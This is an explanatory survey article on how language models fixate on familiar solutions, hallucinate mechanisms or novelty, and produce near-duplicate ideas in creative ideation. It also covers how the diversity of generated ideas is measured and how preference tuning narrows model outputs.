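# Fixation, hallucination and variant generation as failure modes of language models in creative ideation

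## Background: idea generation, design fixation and the three failures

Fixation, hallucination and variant generation are three ways language models fail when people ask them for new ideas. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Designers, engineers and scientists use these models to suggest products, mechanisms and research questions. The suggestions arrive quickly and read well, but many stay close to well-known solutions (fixation). Some rely on a mechanism that doesn't exist or are falsely described as new (hallucination). A long list may also contain only a few distinct concepts, repeated with small changes of material, feature or user (variant generation).

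Much of the vocabulary comes from psychologists and design researchers, who studied fixation in people decades before anyone used machines to generate ideas.

### Idea generation in design

Idea generation, or ideation, is the part of design work in which people propose possible solutions before committing to one. Engineers commonly divide design into clarifying the task, conceptual design, embodiment design (settling the layout and main parts) and detail design. Most research on ideation is about conceptual design, where the designer chooses the principle by which the product will work. Crilly and Cardoso (2017) point out in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* that the other stages need creativity too.

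A designer might be asked to keep a takeaway portion of soup hot for an hour without a battery or mains power. The designer could insulate the soup, heat it, store heat next to it, or shorten the journey. Nobody knows at the start which option will be best, because costs, weight and customers' habits become clear only as the work goes on. Changing the principle costs little while the design is on paper, but becomes expensive once a factory has bought the moulds. In *Fixation by Design*, Song calls early design a time of "productive uncertainty", in which designers come to understand the task by working on it.

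Generating many ideas helps only if the ideas are distinct. If foam proves too bulky for the delivery bag, ten designs for foam sleeves all fail. This is why Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, prefer to count the different principles a designer finds for each main sub-function, rather than counting designs as many experiments do. It also helps to continue past the first few ideas. People tend to begin with whatever is easiest to recall, so a designer who stops early keeps mostly common ideas. In one of their earlier experiments, Perttula and Liikkanen found that ideas came from less common categories as a session went on, while the number of ideas fell.

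### Design fixation in people

In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith, at Texas A&M University, published the experiments that gave design fixation its name. They defined it as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits the output of conceptual design. *Methodological diversity and theoretical integration* (Crilly, 2019) describes the experiments in full. In three studies, students worked on problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some students received only the brief, while others also received a picture of an example solution that Jansson and Smith had deliberately designed to violate some of the requirements. A reconstruction of the coffee-cup brief, *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, specifies an inexpensive, durable cup that can be used with one hand and has no straw or mouthpiece.

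The students who had the picture repeated its key features, including its faults, more often than the control group did, even when the instructions told them to avoid particular features. A fourth study, which later authors seldom mention, found the same effect in professional designers. Jansson and Smith took the copying to be unconscious, since nobody deliberately copies a fault that the brief forbids.

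They had drawn on two older findings about mental blocks. One is functional fixedness, which Karl Duncker described in 1945. Familiarity with an object's usual use keeps people from thinking of another. Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that no wax dripped on the table below. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Few people thought of it, and in later work people given an empty box were about twice as likely to succeed.

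The other is the Einstellung effect, also called mental set, in which a method that has worked before keeps people from noticing a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water jar problems. For example, people can measure out 100 units with jars of 21, 127 and 3 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly describe the usual sequence in *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks*. The same long routine solves the first five problems. It also solves the next two, but so does a much simpler method, such as adding 15 and 3 to get 18 from jars of 15, 39 and 3. Most people carried on with the long routine. Only the simple method solves the problem after that, and many people declared it insoluble, while people who hadn't practised the long routine solved it quickly.

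Experts also fixate on familiar solutions. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) describes a study of chess players who had found a familiar five-move checkmate and had to look for a shorter one. The players said they were searching for it, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the mate they had already found.

Neroni and colleagues argue that design fixation, though named after functional fixedness, is closer to mental set, because the designer has a function to fulfil and fails to imagine new structures for it. They tested this by adapting the jar sequence to a computer game about building bridges. In the first trials, a bridge stood only if it used every available anchor point. In later trials, a cheaper bridge with fewer anchor points would also carry the train, but participants who had become set in the first approach missed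 it. They had fixated on their own earlier solutions without being shown a picture. A program that writes long lists could likewise fixate on its own earlier items.

Even experts show design fixation. *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues) found it among academics who teach and study engineering design. They were designing a peanut sheller that needs no electricity, and only partly noticed their own fixation. But the effect depends heavily on the setting. *Fixation Effects* (Purcell, Williams and colleagues, 1993) reproduced it only when the designers came from the original discipline and saw the original picture. *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (Chrysikou and Weisberg, 2003) found it among 89 undergraduates working on the bicycle rack and the coffee cup, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixation requires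 a designer's expertise. In that study, unlike the original, telling people to avoid the example's faults removed the effect entirely. It isn't settled when such an instruction works.

The explanation is in dispute too. Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that unconscious copying fully explains fixation. A designer may deliberately reuse part of an example because it works. If the example is an obvious idea, people who see it can no longer contribute it themselves, so their total falls for purely statistical reasons. In support, they cite an experiment in which people who saw the examples at the start covered fewer categories than people who saw them after twenty minutes.

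Examples can help as well as harm. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, reviewed 43 design studies and found that people given examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but the ideas were more novel.

Crilly and Cardoso propose a broader definition, in which fixation is any restricted exploration of possible designs that results from an unconscious bias, whether from a picture, experience or an assumption. For language models, it is best to drop the word "unconscious" and define fixation by observable behaviour, as staying close to a familiar solution or to one's own earlier ideas when other solutions are available. Some tasks test for this without showing any example, such as the egg task, which asks for ways to keep a dropped egg from breaking.

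### How a language model writes a list of ideas

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions and good answers. They also apply preference tuning, in which human raters, or models standing in for them, compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Preference tuning also tends to narrow the range of answers.

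To write an answer, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. When a user asks for ten ways to keep soup hot, the model begins with whatever is probable after such a request, very likely something about insulation. By the sixth idea, its input contains the request and the first five ideas. Many current models first produce working text in which they draft and discard candidates, but they generate that text token by token too. The sampling procedure itself has no step that lists the possible solutions and picks ten that differ widely.

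The earlier text lets the model avoid repeating the foam sleeve, but it also makes similar ideas more probable. Lists in the training text tend to continue as they began, so after five ideas about containers, a sixth is likely. The resemblance to a student with a faulty coffee cup on the desk is suggestive, but similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar causes. A new session, which starts without memory of any other conversation, contains no earlier list, so the model may well open with insulation again.

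Users and developers can adjust the random draw with a setting called temperature. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program draws it with probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose that after "wrap the cup in a" the model assigns 60% to "sleeve", 30% to "towel" and 10% to "blanket". At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even but never changes their order, so "sleeve" remains the most likely. Temperature also affects every token, including those that have no bearing on the idea, and a different draw often yields different wording for the same concept. At very high temperatures the text stops making sense.

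To compare many ideas at once, researchers often turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar content lie close together. The usual score for closeness is cosine similarity. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two lists taken as arrows. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. With only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96; real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The score reflects what a text is about, which is only loosely tied to how a device works. A foam sleeve for soup and a chemical heater for soup may score as near neighbours because both descriptions are full of soup.

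### The three failures in one example

Here are four answers that a model might give to the soup brief. They are invented for illustration.

| Answer | What is wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the cup in a foam sleeve." | A familiar solution | Comparing many answers with the solutions people already know |
| "Make the sleeve of felted wool, with a pocket for the spoon." | A variant of the sleeve | Sorting the ideas by working principle |
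| "Line the cup with a ceramic that vibrates in step with the water molecules, so that heat cannot escape." | An invented mechanism | Physics, a calculation or a prototype |
| "Introduce the first cup that heats itself: press the base, and quicklime mixes with water." | An existing product presented as new | A search of products and patents |

The foam sleeve is a good answer, and it is evidence of fixation only if the model keeps proposing insulation when it could also propose heating or heat storage. Showing this requires many answers and some record of which ideas count as familiar, much as Jansson and Smith needed a control group.

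A variant is an idea that keeps the working principle of an existing concept and changes only a feature, a material, a user or a setting. The woollen sleeve may be a real improvement, and product development depends on such improvements. Variant generation becomes a failure when a list of forty ideas contains only three principles and the user believes there are forty options. It is often the visible result of fixation, but each can occur without the other. Fifty separate sessions that each return one foam sleeve show fixation without a list of variants, and a long list can consist of variants of a concept that was unusual to begin with.

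Hallucination is the general term for fluent text from a model that is false or has no basis. In ideation it takes two main forms. One is an invented mechanism, a plausible explanation of how a concept would work that has no basis in established knowledge. The ceramic lining is an example. Style is a weak clue that it is invented, because a wax lining that absorbs heat as it melts and releases it as it sets sounds about as exotic but does work. The other form is a false claim about what is new. The self-heating cup has a sound mechanism, since quicklime gives off heat when it meets water, and it adds a different principle to a list of sleeves. The only false part is the word "first", because manufacturers have sold self-heating cans for decades.

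All three failures can appear in a single answer, such as "the first woollen sleeve with a molecular-resonance lining". They all come from how the model samples text. A request for a bold new product makes it probable that the model will describe a recognisable product, explain it confidently and claim that nothing like it exists. Sampling includes no step that checks the explanation against physics or the claim of novelty against a patent register, unless the model has tools for doing so and uses them.

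The three failures need separate tests because an answer can pass one test and fail another. The ceramic lining is unlike the other three answers and probably unlike anything on sale, so a measure that rewards difference would rank it high. An engineer checking only feasibility would reject it and pass the other three, including the one falsely described as a "first". Catching that error requires a check of prior work, meaning the products, patents, papers or other records that already contain an idea or part of it. Reducing one failure may also worsen another, since a prompt that steers a model away from familiar solutions steers it towards subjects where it has less established knowledge to draw on.

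### New to whom?

A person who thinks of a self-heating can without ever having heard of one has an idea that is new to them but not to the world, and a patent examiner or a competitor will care only whether it is new to the world. People also misjudge whether an idea is new to them. Perttula and Liikkanen discuss cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, in which someone reproduces an idea they have met before and believes it to be their own.

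What counts as new to the author is hard to define when the author is a language model. The training text covers a large share of what people have published, and the model has no list of that text to consult. An idea can be absent from the conversation and unknown to the user but still appear in an old catalogue in the training data. A more useful measure is novelty, which is how far an idea differs from what already exists. Diversity is a separate measure of how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. Ten well-known but unrelated ways of keeping soup hot are diverse without being novel, while ten versions of one unheard-of device have high novelty but little diversity.

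## How the variety of a set of ideas is measured

A list of forty ways to keep soup hot may contain forty distinct concepts or only three, and researchers measure this variety in several ways. Engineers group ideas by how the ideas work. Computer scientists more often calculate distances between embeddings or have a language model group the ideas. These methods can give different results for the same list, so a claim that a list is diverse is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

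### Quantity, quality, novelty and variety

*Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2003) proposed four measures that design researchers still use. The measures were intended to let researchers compare methods of generating ideas, such as brainstorming, by judging the ideas each method produces.

Quantity is the number of ideas. Shah and colleagues count every idea a participant writes down, even a near-repeat, because their variety score accounts for differences between ideas. A program that produces forty foam sleeves in a few seconds therefore gets full credit for all forty. Sorensen, Ashworth and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity*, found no published study that corrected the count for closely related ideas. In the system they propose, the first idea in a group of related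 ideas gets full credit for the design space it covers, and each later one gets less.

Quality is how feasible an idea is and how closely it meets the specification. Scoring it takes knowledge of the field. Shah and colleagues, for example, scored four designs of a connecting link using rules about weight and ease of manufacture. The score is an estimate because nobody has built the design yet.

Their novelty score measures how unusual an idea is compared with other ideas. They illustrate it with 46 student devices from a contest to travel as far as possible on a fixed volume of pressurised air. The researcher picks attributes, such as the means of propulsion or the medium of travel, and counts how many entries share each solution. If $T$ entries address an attribute and $C$ of them use a given solution, the solution scores

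$$S = 10 \cdot \frac{T - C}{T}.$$

Two of the 46 devices travelled on water, which gives a score of about 9.6, while 34 travelled on the ground, which gives 2.6. A device's novelty score is the weighted average of its scores over the attributes. It measures rarity within a collection, which can differ a good deal from distance from what already exists. In a collection of foam sleeves, a self-heating cup would score very high, although it isn't a new product. Shah and colleagues also describe a version in which researchers write down the expected solutions beforehand. This comes closer to a comparison with existing products but depends on who writes the list. The two versions agreed closely in the contest (a correlation of 0.94), but they agreed less with the students' own ratings (about 0.6).

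Variety belongs to a whole set of ideas. For each function of the device, the researcher draws a family tree with four levels. The top level separates ideas by physical principle, the next by working principle, the third by embodiment and the last by detail. In the soup example, slowing the loss of heat and adding heat are different physical principles. A foam wall and a vacuum wall slow the loss by different working principles. A foam sleeve and a foam-lined bag differ in embodiment, and two sleeves of different thickness differ only in detail. Each branch earns 10, 6, 3 or 1 points according to its level, and a level with a single branch earns nothing. The variety score is

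$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j \sum_{k=1}^{4} S_k\, b_{jk},$$

where $n$ is the number of ideas, $f_j$ the weight of function $j$, $S_k$ the points for level $k$ and $b_{jk}$ the number of branches at that level. Eleven ideas for one function, with 2, 5, 6 and 4 branches from top to bottom, score (20 + 30 + 18 + 4)/11, or about 6.5 out of a possible 10. In another example, two students each sketched six machines for collecting golf balls. One student drew some form of shovel on wheels every time and scored 2.6. The other kept changing the way the machine picked up the balls and scored 8.7.

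A variant, meaning an idea that keeps the working principle, adds branches only at the two lowest levels. This makes the tree the most direct measure of variant generation available, but its arithmetic has faults. Sorensen and colleagues object that dividing by $n$ turns the score into an average. A list of one foam sleeve and one chemical heater scores 20/2, the full 10. Adding three more sleeves that differ only in detail lowers the score to 24/5, or 4.8, although the user has lost nothing, so a designer could raise the score by deleting ideas.

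The weights are also arbitrary. *Refined metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a replacement for the variety score. According to *Design Variety Measurement using Sharma-Mittal Entropy* (Ahmed, Ramachandran and colleagues), the new score used weights of 10, 5, 2 and 1 and was meant to avoid counting the same idea at several levels of the tree. Ahmed and colleagues found that both tree scores gave the same value to about 30% of the sets they compared. A simpler index, adapted from one that economists use to measure market concentration, distinguished more sets and matched human judgements of variety better on two datasets. It needs no tree, but it also doesn't account for choices that depend on each other, such as an electric motor that needs electricity.

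### Average distance and the Vendi score

Someone still has to decide what principle each idea uses, which is slow work for thousands of ideas. Embeddings avoid it. The usual score is the average distance between all pairs of ideas, which *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) applies to 45,000 research ideas from ten language models:

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - z_i \cdot z_j\right).$$

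Here $z_i$ is the embedding of idea $i$, scaled to length 1, so $z_i \cdot z_j$ is the cosine similarity. The score is 0 if all the embeddings are identical and 1 if they are all at right angles to one another. Averages of this kind don't require embeddings. *Assessing the Variety of a Concept Space Using an Unbiased Estimate* (2024) proposes one, Rao's quadratic index, for engineering concepts.

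The average hardly moves once a set is moderately diverse. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out this fault and offer an alternative. They start from a table $K$ that holds the similarity of every idea to every other, divide it by the number of ideas $n$, and calculate its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. The Vendi score is

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

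The eigenvalues are easiest to understand when the ideas fall into groups, with identical embeddings within each group and embeddings at right angles between groups. Each non-zero eigenvalue is then one group's share of the list, and the formula gives what ecologists call the effective number of species. This number runs from 1, when all ideas are the same, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. For forty ideas in equal groups of this kind, the two scores compare as follows.

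| Groups among the forty ideas | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 8 |

The Vendi score also reflects whether ideas vary in independent ways. For example, one list might have two insulated cups and two heated bags, and another an insulated cup, an insulated bag, a heated cup and a heated bag. If two ideas have a similarity of 1 when they share both method and container, 0.5 when they share one, and 0 when they share neither, both lists have an average pairwise distance of 0.67. The Vendi score is 2 for the first list and about 2.8 for the second, which contains more distinct ideas.

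A single unusual idea adds little to the Vendi Score. A set of 36 sleeves and four heaters scores only about 1.4, though a designer may care more about the heaters than the sleeves. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proposes some versions that give rare items more weight and others that are more sensitive to duplicates.

The phrase "effective number" also suggests more precision than the score has with real embeddings. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a tool for such measurements, reports that about 800 essays by people had a Vendi score of 89 with an embedding model for meaning and 3.3 with one for style. Neither figure is a count of anything in the essays. For this reason, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares Vendi scores only when they come from the same embedding model.

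### How wording distorts embeddings

An embedding reflects an idea's wording as well as its content. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples from a study of ideas for fitness products. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day to strengthen the body. Another suggested eating plenty of fruit daily and named apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of these two ideas was only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. The Vendi formula counts the fruit pair as about 1.9 ideas and the equipment pair as about 1.5.

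The fruit pair is the more convincing of the two. A kettlebell and a jump rope are different objects, but "add sensors and an app" is the same concept applied to both, so a designer worried about variants might accept the high similarity. Still, people phrase similar thoughts in many ways while a model tends to keep one style, so embeddings can make human ideas look more diverse than they are and make a model's ideas look less diverse.

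The essay test in *emb-diversity* shows how much measured variety depends on the embedding. With the model for meaning, human and machine essays on the same topics had almost the same average distance, 0.825 and 0.824. With the model for style, the human essays scored 0.348 and the machine essays 0.089. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) notes that general-purpose embeddings combine meaning and style, and it used a set of measures fixed in advance so that its result wouldn't depend on a single measure.

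Switching to another embedding model may not help when the differences that matter are in approach. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four embedding models on solutions to mathematics problems. With all four, cosine distance did not reliably detect differences in approach beyond coarse surface differences. This finding may carry over to product design, since a foam sleeve and a chemical heater also differ mainly in approach.

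Agreement among several embedding scores is also weak evidence that they are accurate. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) ranks different ways of letting models collaborate on ideas, and takes the similar rankings from three embedding measures as a sign that the result doesn't depend on one formula. That inference is reasonable, but any distortion in the embeddings would affect all three measures. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) expects its average distance and Vendi score to agree because it calculates both from the same table of similarities.

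Deng and colleagues compared the diversity of ideas from people and GPT-4o on five measures, dividing each gap by the spread of scores across random groups of ten participants. The standardised gap was between 5.0 and 6.8 on the three category measures. It was 16.4 on an embedding measure that compares each idea with the average of all the others, which supports their suspicion that embedding scores distort the gap. But it was only 4.6, less than on any category measure, on another embedding measure, which treats ideas as one concept when their similarity exceeds 0.8. The human ideas were more diverse on all five measures, so the evidence gives more reason to doubt the size of a gap in embedding scores than its direction.

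### Counting categories

To keep wording from affecting the measurement, Deng and colleagues gave each fitness idea one category on each of three dimensions: industry context (such as strength or recovery), psychological need (such as convenience) and product form (such as an app or a wearable). A portable dumbbell set for holidays falls under strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The first two measures are how many of the 28 categories (nine contexts, nine needs and ten forms) and how many of the 810 possible combinations a set of ideas covers. The third is the average number of dimensions, out of three, on which two ideas differ.

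Their worked example has two ideas. One is classed under cardio and endurance, progress and mastery, and subscription or coaching. The other is classed under strength and muscle, progress and mastery, and smart equipment. The ideas share a need, progress and mastery, so together they cover five categories rather than six. They form two combinations and differ on two dimensions, so the distance between them is 2. A smart jump rope, classed under cardio, progress and smart equipment, could be added as a third idea.

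| Measure | Two ideas | With the jump rope |
|---|---|---|
| Categories covered | 5 | 5 |
| Combinations covered | 2 | 3 |
| Average number of differing dimensions | 2 | 1.33 |

Adding an idea to a set can leave one measure of variety unchanged, raise another and lower a third. Coverage cannot fall as a set grows, so comparisons of coverage need sets of equal size. The average distance between ideas falls whenever someone adds an idea that lies between the existing ones.

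Deng and colleagues also count the categories a session has covered after each idea, then fit a straight line to the running total. The slope is the number of new categories per idea. It can't exceed 3, and a flatter line indicates more fixation. If the three ideas above came from one session in that order, the totals would be 3, 5 and 5 and the slope would be 1. The slope doesn't count new combinations of old categories, so it may overstate fixation. They apply the other three measures to only the first idea of each session, to separate repetition between sessions from narrowing within a session.

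The categories involve a good deal of judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed 21, and the researchers revised them into 28. For example, they merged "guidance" with "progress tracking" because many products fitted both. Other choices would have changed the totals. GPT-4o labelled the ideas, and when Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled them again, the two models agreed 77% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The same human ideas covered 208 combinations under GPT-4o's labels and 224 under Gemini's, so small differences in coverage mean little.

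A larger limitation for anyone interested in mechanisms is that none of the three dimensions records a working principle. A wristband that estimates effort from the pulse and one that analyses sweat could receive identical labels, while the same sensor concept would count as a different idea if it were moved from strength training to recovery. In the tree used by Shah and colleagues, the two wristbands would separate near the top. The category measures suit questions about the range of products and needs, which the business-school researchers who developed them set out to study.

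### NoveltyBench and GENIE

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Each new answer joins an existing group if the model judges it equivalent to a randomly chosen member of that group, and otherwise starts a new group. The score, called distinct$_k$, is the number of groups among $k$ answers.

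A second score, called utility, adds quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability $p$, which the benchmark sets at 0.8:

$$U_k = \frac{g_1 u_1 + p\, g_2 u_2 + \dots + p^{k-1} g_k u_k}{1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}}.$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new group and 0 if it doesn't. The quality $u_i$ runs from 1 to 10 and comes from a model trained to predict people's preferences. Ten copies of a perfect answer score about 2.2, because only the first copy counts.

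Despite its name, NoveltyBench measures diversity, since it compares a model's answers only with one another. Twenty models, mostly from 2024, answered each of 1,100 prompts ten times in separate sessions. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers per prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. The prompts range from riddles to car recommendations, so these figures don't transfer directly to design. They also depend on a trained model that groups the answers only roughly. On 100 held-out pairs, it matched human labels 79% of the time according to the paper's main text and 71% according to its appendix.

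*GENIE* (2026) compares a text with a stated population of other texts, and reports a separate score for each feature, such as plot or setting. A language model first lists the features that matter for the task. It then writes questions for the prompt, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each to a feature. Another model compares the answers found in the new text with those found in the population. For text $d$, question $q$ and population $P$, the score is

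$$G(d,q) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \text{dissim}(a_d, a_p),$$

where $a_d$ and $a_p$ are the answers in the two texts. The score for a feature is the average over its questions.

The researchers tested several measures on 100 stories by rewriting one feature at a time or paraphrasing the story without changing its content. A good measure should give a different result when the plot changes but not when the story is only paraphrased. GENIE's result shifted by 0.71 standard deviations after a change of plot and by 0.03 after a paraphrase. The result from NoveltyBench's grouping model shifted more after paraphrases (0.69) than after any change of content, although its developers had trained it on much shorter texts.

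Cosine distance did better than the criticism that it is sensitive to wording would suggest. Its scores for paraphrases passed a test of statistical equivalence. But its response to a paraphrase was 0.45, compared with 0.22 for a new plot, so it is hard to call the measure insensitive to wording. Embeddings may also work better on long stories than on ideas of a dozen words, where a few changed nouns make up much of the text.

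GENIE's approach is attractive for design ideas because one of its questions could be directly about the working principle, such as "What keeps the soup hot?", but so far its developers have tested it only on creative writing. Its scores also depend on the choice of population, and a few thousand model-written texts are a poor stand-in for everything that already exists.

### What diversity scores leave out

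All of these diversity measures compare ideas with other ideas, so nonsense can score well. *GENIE* had to discard incoherent stories because they looked highly novel. In NoveltyBench, the very small model Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of distinct answers, 6.7 out of ten, but its utility of 2.8 was below GPT-4o's 3.3. The vibrating ceramic soup lining would add a new branch at the top of the variety tree if the person drawing the tree believed the description.

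A high variety score also doesn't show that any idea in the set is new to the world. To check that, someone has to search prior work or use a novelty judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an idea is new.

Shah and colleagues advise against adding their four scores together, because each describes something different. For example, in their air-powered contest, a catapult and a device that used an explosive release of pressure both received a novelty score of 8.46, the highest of the 46 entries. But the catapult travelled 200 feet, while the other device travelled about four.

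## How training makes a model favour typical ideas

The pull towards familiar solutions begins in the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict text by a very large number of authors. Deng and colleagues contrast this with a crowd of people, each of whom knows only a small and peculiar part of what humanity knows, a division they call knowledge partitioning. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, and a sedentary software engineer an app that turns workouts into a game. Text prediction merges the writing of all its authors into one distribution, and every new session draws from it.

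Merging alone can't explain why the answers are so narrow. If one person in a hundred would propose the migration app, a model that gave each answer as often as people do would propose it in about 1% of sessions, and a hundred sessions would be roughly as varied as a hundred people. Merging does remove lasting differences between sessions, since no session starts with a birdwatcher's memories unless the prompt supplies them. But the answers can only become less varied than people's if something also makes the rarer ideas less probable. The wording of the request may contribute by making the model continue in the style of a marketing list, and later training accounts for much of the remaining effect.

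### How preference tuning sharpens the distribution

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the narrowing to the people who rate models' answers. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters show this typicality bias, preference tuning will reward typical answers.

Let $p(y)$ be the base model's probability for an answer $y$, and $u(y)$ the answer's true quality. The reward that raters give is then

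$$r(y) = u(y) + a \log p(y),$$

where $a$ is the weight they put on typicality. The base model's probability can stand in for typicality because a base model gives high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. Preference tuning looks for new probabilities $q$ that earn a high average reward while staying near the base model:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_q[r(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

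The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over answers drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and $b$ sets how strongly it holds the tuned model back. Collecting terms turns the whole expression into a constant minus $b$ times the divergence between $q$ and a distribution proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$. A divergence is never negative, so the best choice of $q$ is that distribution itself. Putting in the reward gives

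$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1 + a/b}\, e^{u(y)/b}.$$

The exponent is above 1 whenever raters favour typical text at all. For example, three equally good answers to the soup brief might be a foam sleeve, a vacuum cup and a chemical heater, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The quality factor cancels because it is the same for all three. If $a = b$, the exponent is 2. Squaring the base probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two separate sessions return the same answer rises from 38% to 50%. If $a = 2b$, the exponent is 3 and the sleeve's probability rises to about 0.78.

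This result describes the optimum of the tuning objective, which real training only approaches. Tuning can also narrow a model's answers without typicality bias, because the factor $e^{u(y)/b}$ concentrates probability on whatever the raters score highest. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites evidence that training for a single reward shrinks the range of solutions under several different algorithms. Typicality bias adds a reason for narrowing when answers are equally good, as they usually are early in design.

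### Do raters prefer typical text?

To test the assumption, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $a$ was 0.57 with one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5). Moving an answer from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

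However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. Familiar phrasing is often clearer, and a rater who rewards clarity is not necessarily biased. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so substituting 0.57 into the formula would not give the right exponent. The estimates support a positive $a$ but provide little evidence about how much sharpening to expect.

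The same paper also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This tendency is modest, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

### Base models against tuned models

If tuning sharpens what the base model already favours, a tuned model should give the base model's favourite answer even more often. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found this pattern when they asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 answers from each. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 7 slightly ahead. The tuned versions gave 7 far more often, and their distributions were about ten times as far from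 uniform as the base model's, or more. Larger models were less random than smaller ones.

The tuned models were also easier to beat at rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent with access to the model's probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, and Meta's tuned version lost 50 more than it won.

West and Potts then had people compare four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones written by the base model and two tuned models. Base-model poems won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. Raters' overall preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, which fits the account of typicality bias well. But each contest had only 15 poems, and a win for originality reflects a model's best poem more than its typical output.

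Preference tuning is only one of the stages that follow text prediction. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after every stage. The model is first trained to imitate example answers, then goes through preference tuning and finally reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The table gives the change in average embedding distance over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

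| Version | Imitating examples | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before preference tuning began. Its example answers came from only two other language models, so it learned to imitate a narrow source. The Instruct version learned from a broader set of examples and lost more diversity to preference tuning. Typicality bias therefore can't be the whole explanation, and in some models it may be a minor part. Versions that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they were much less accurate.

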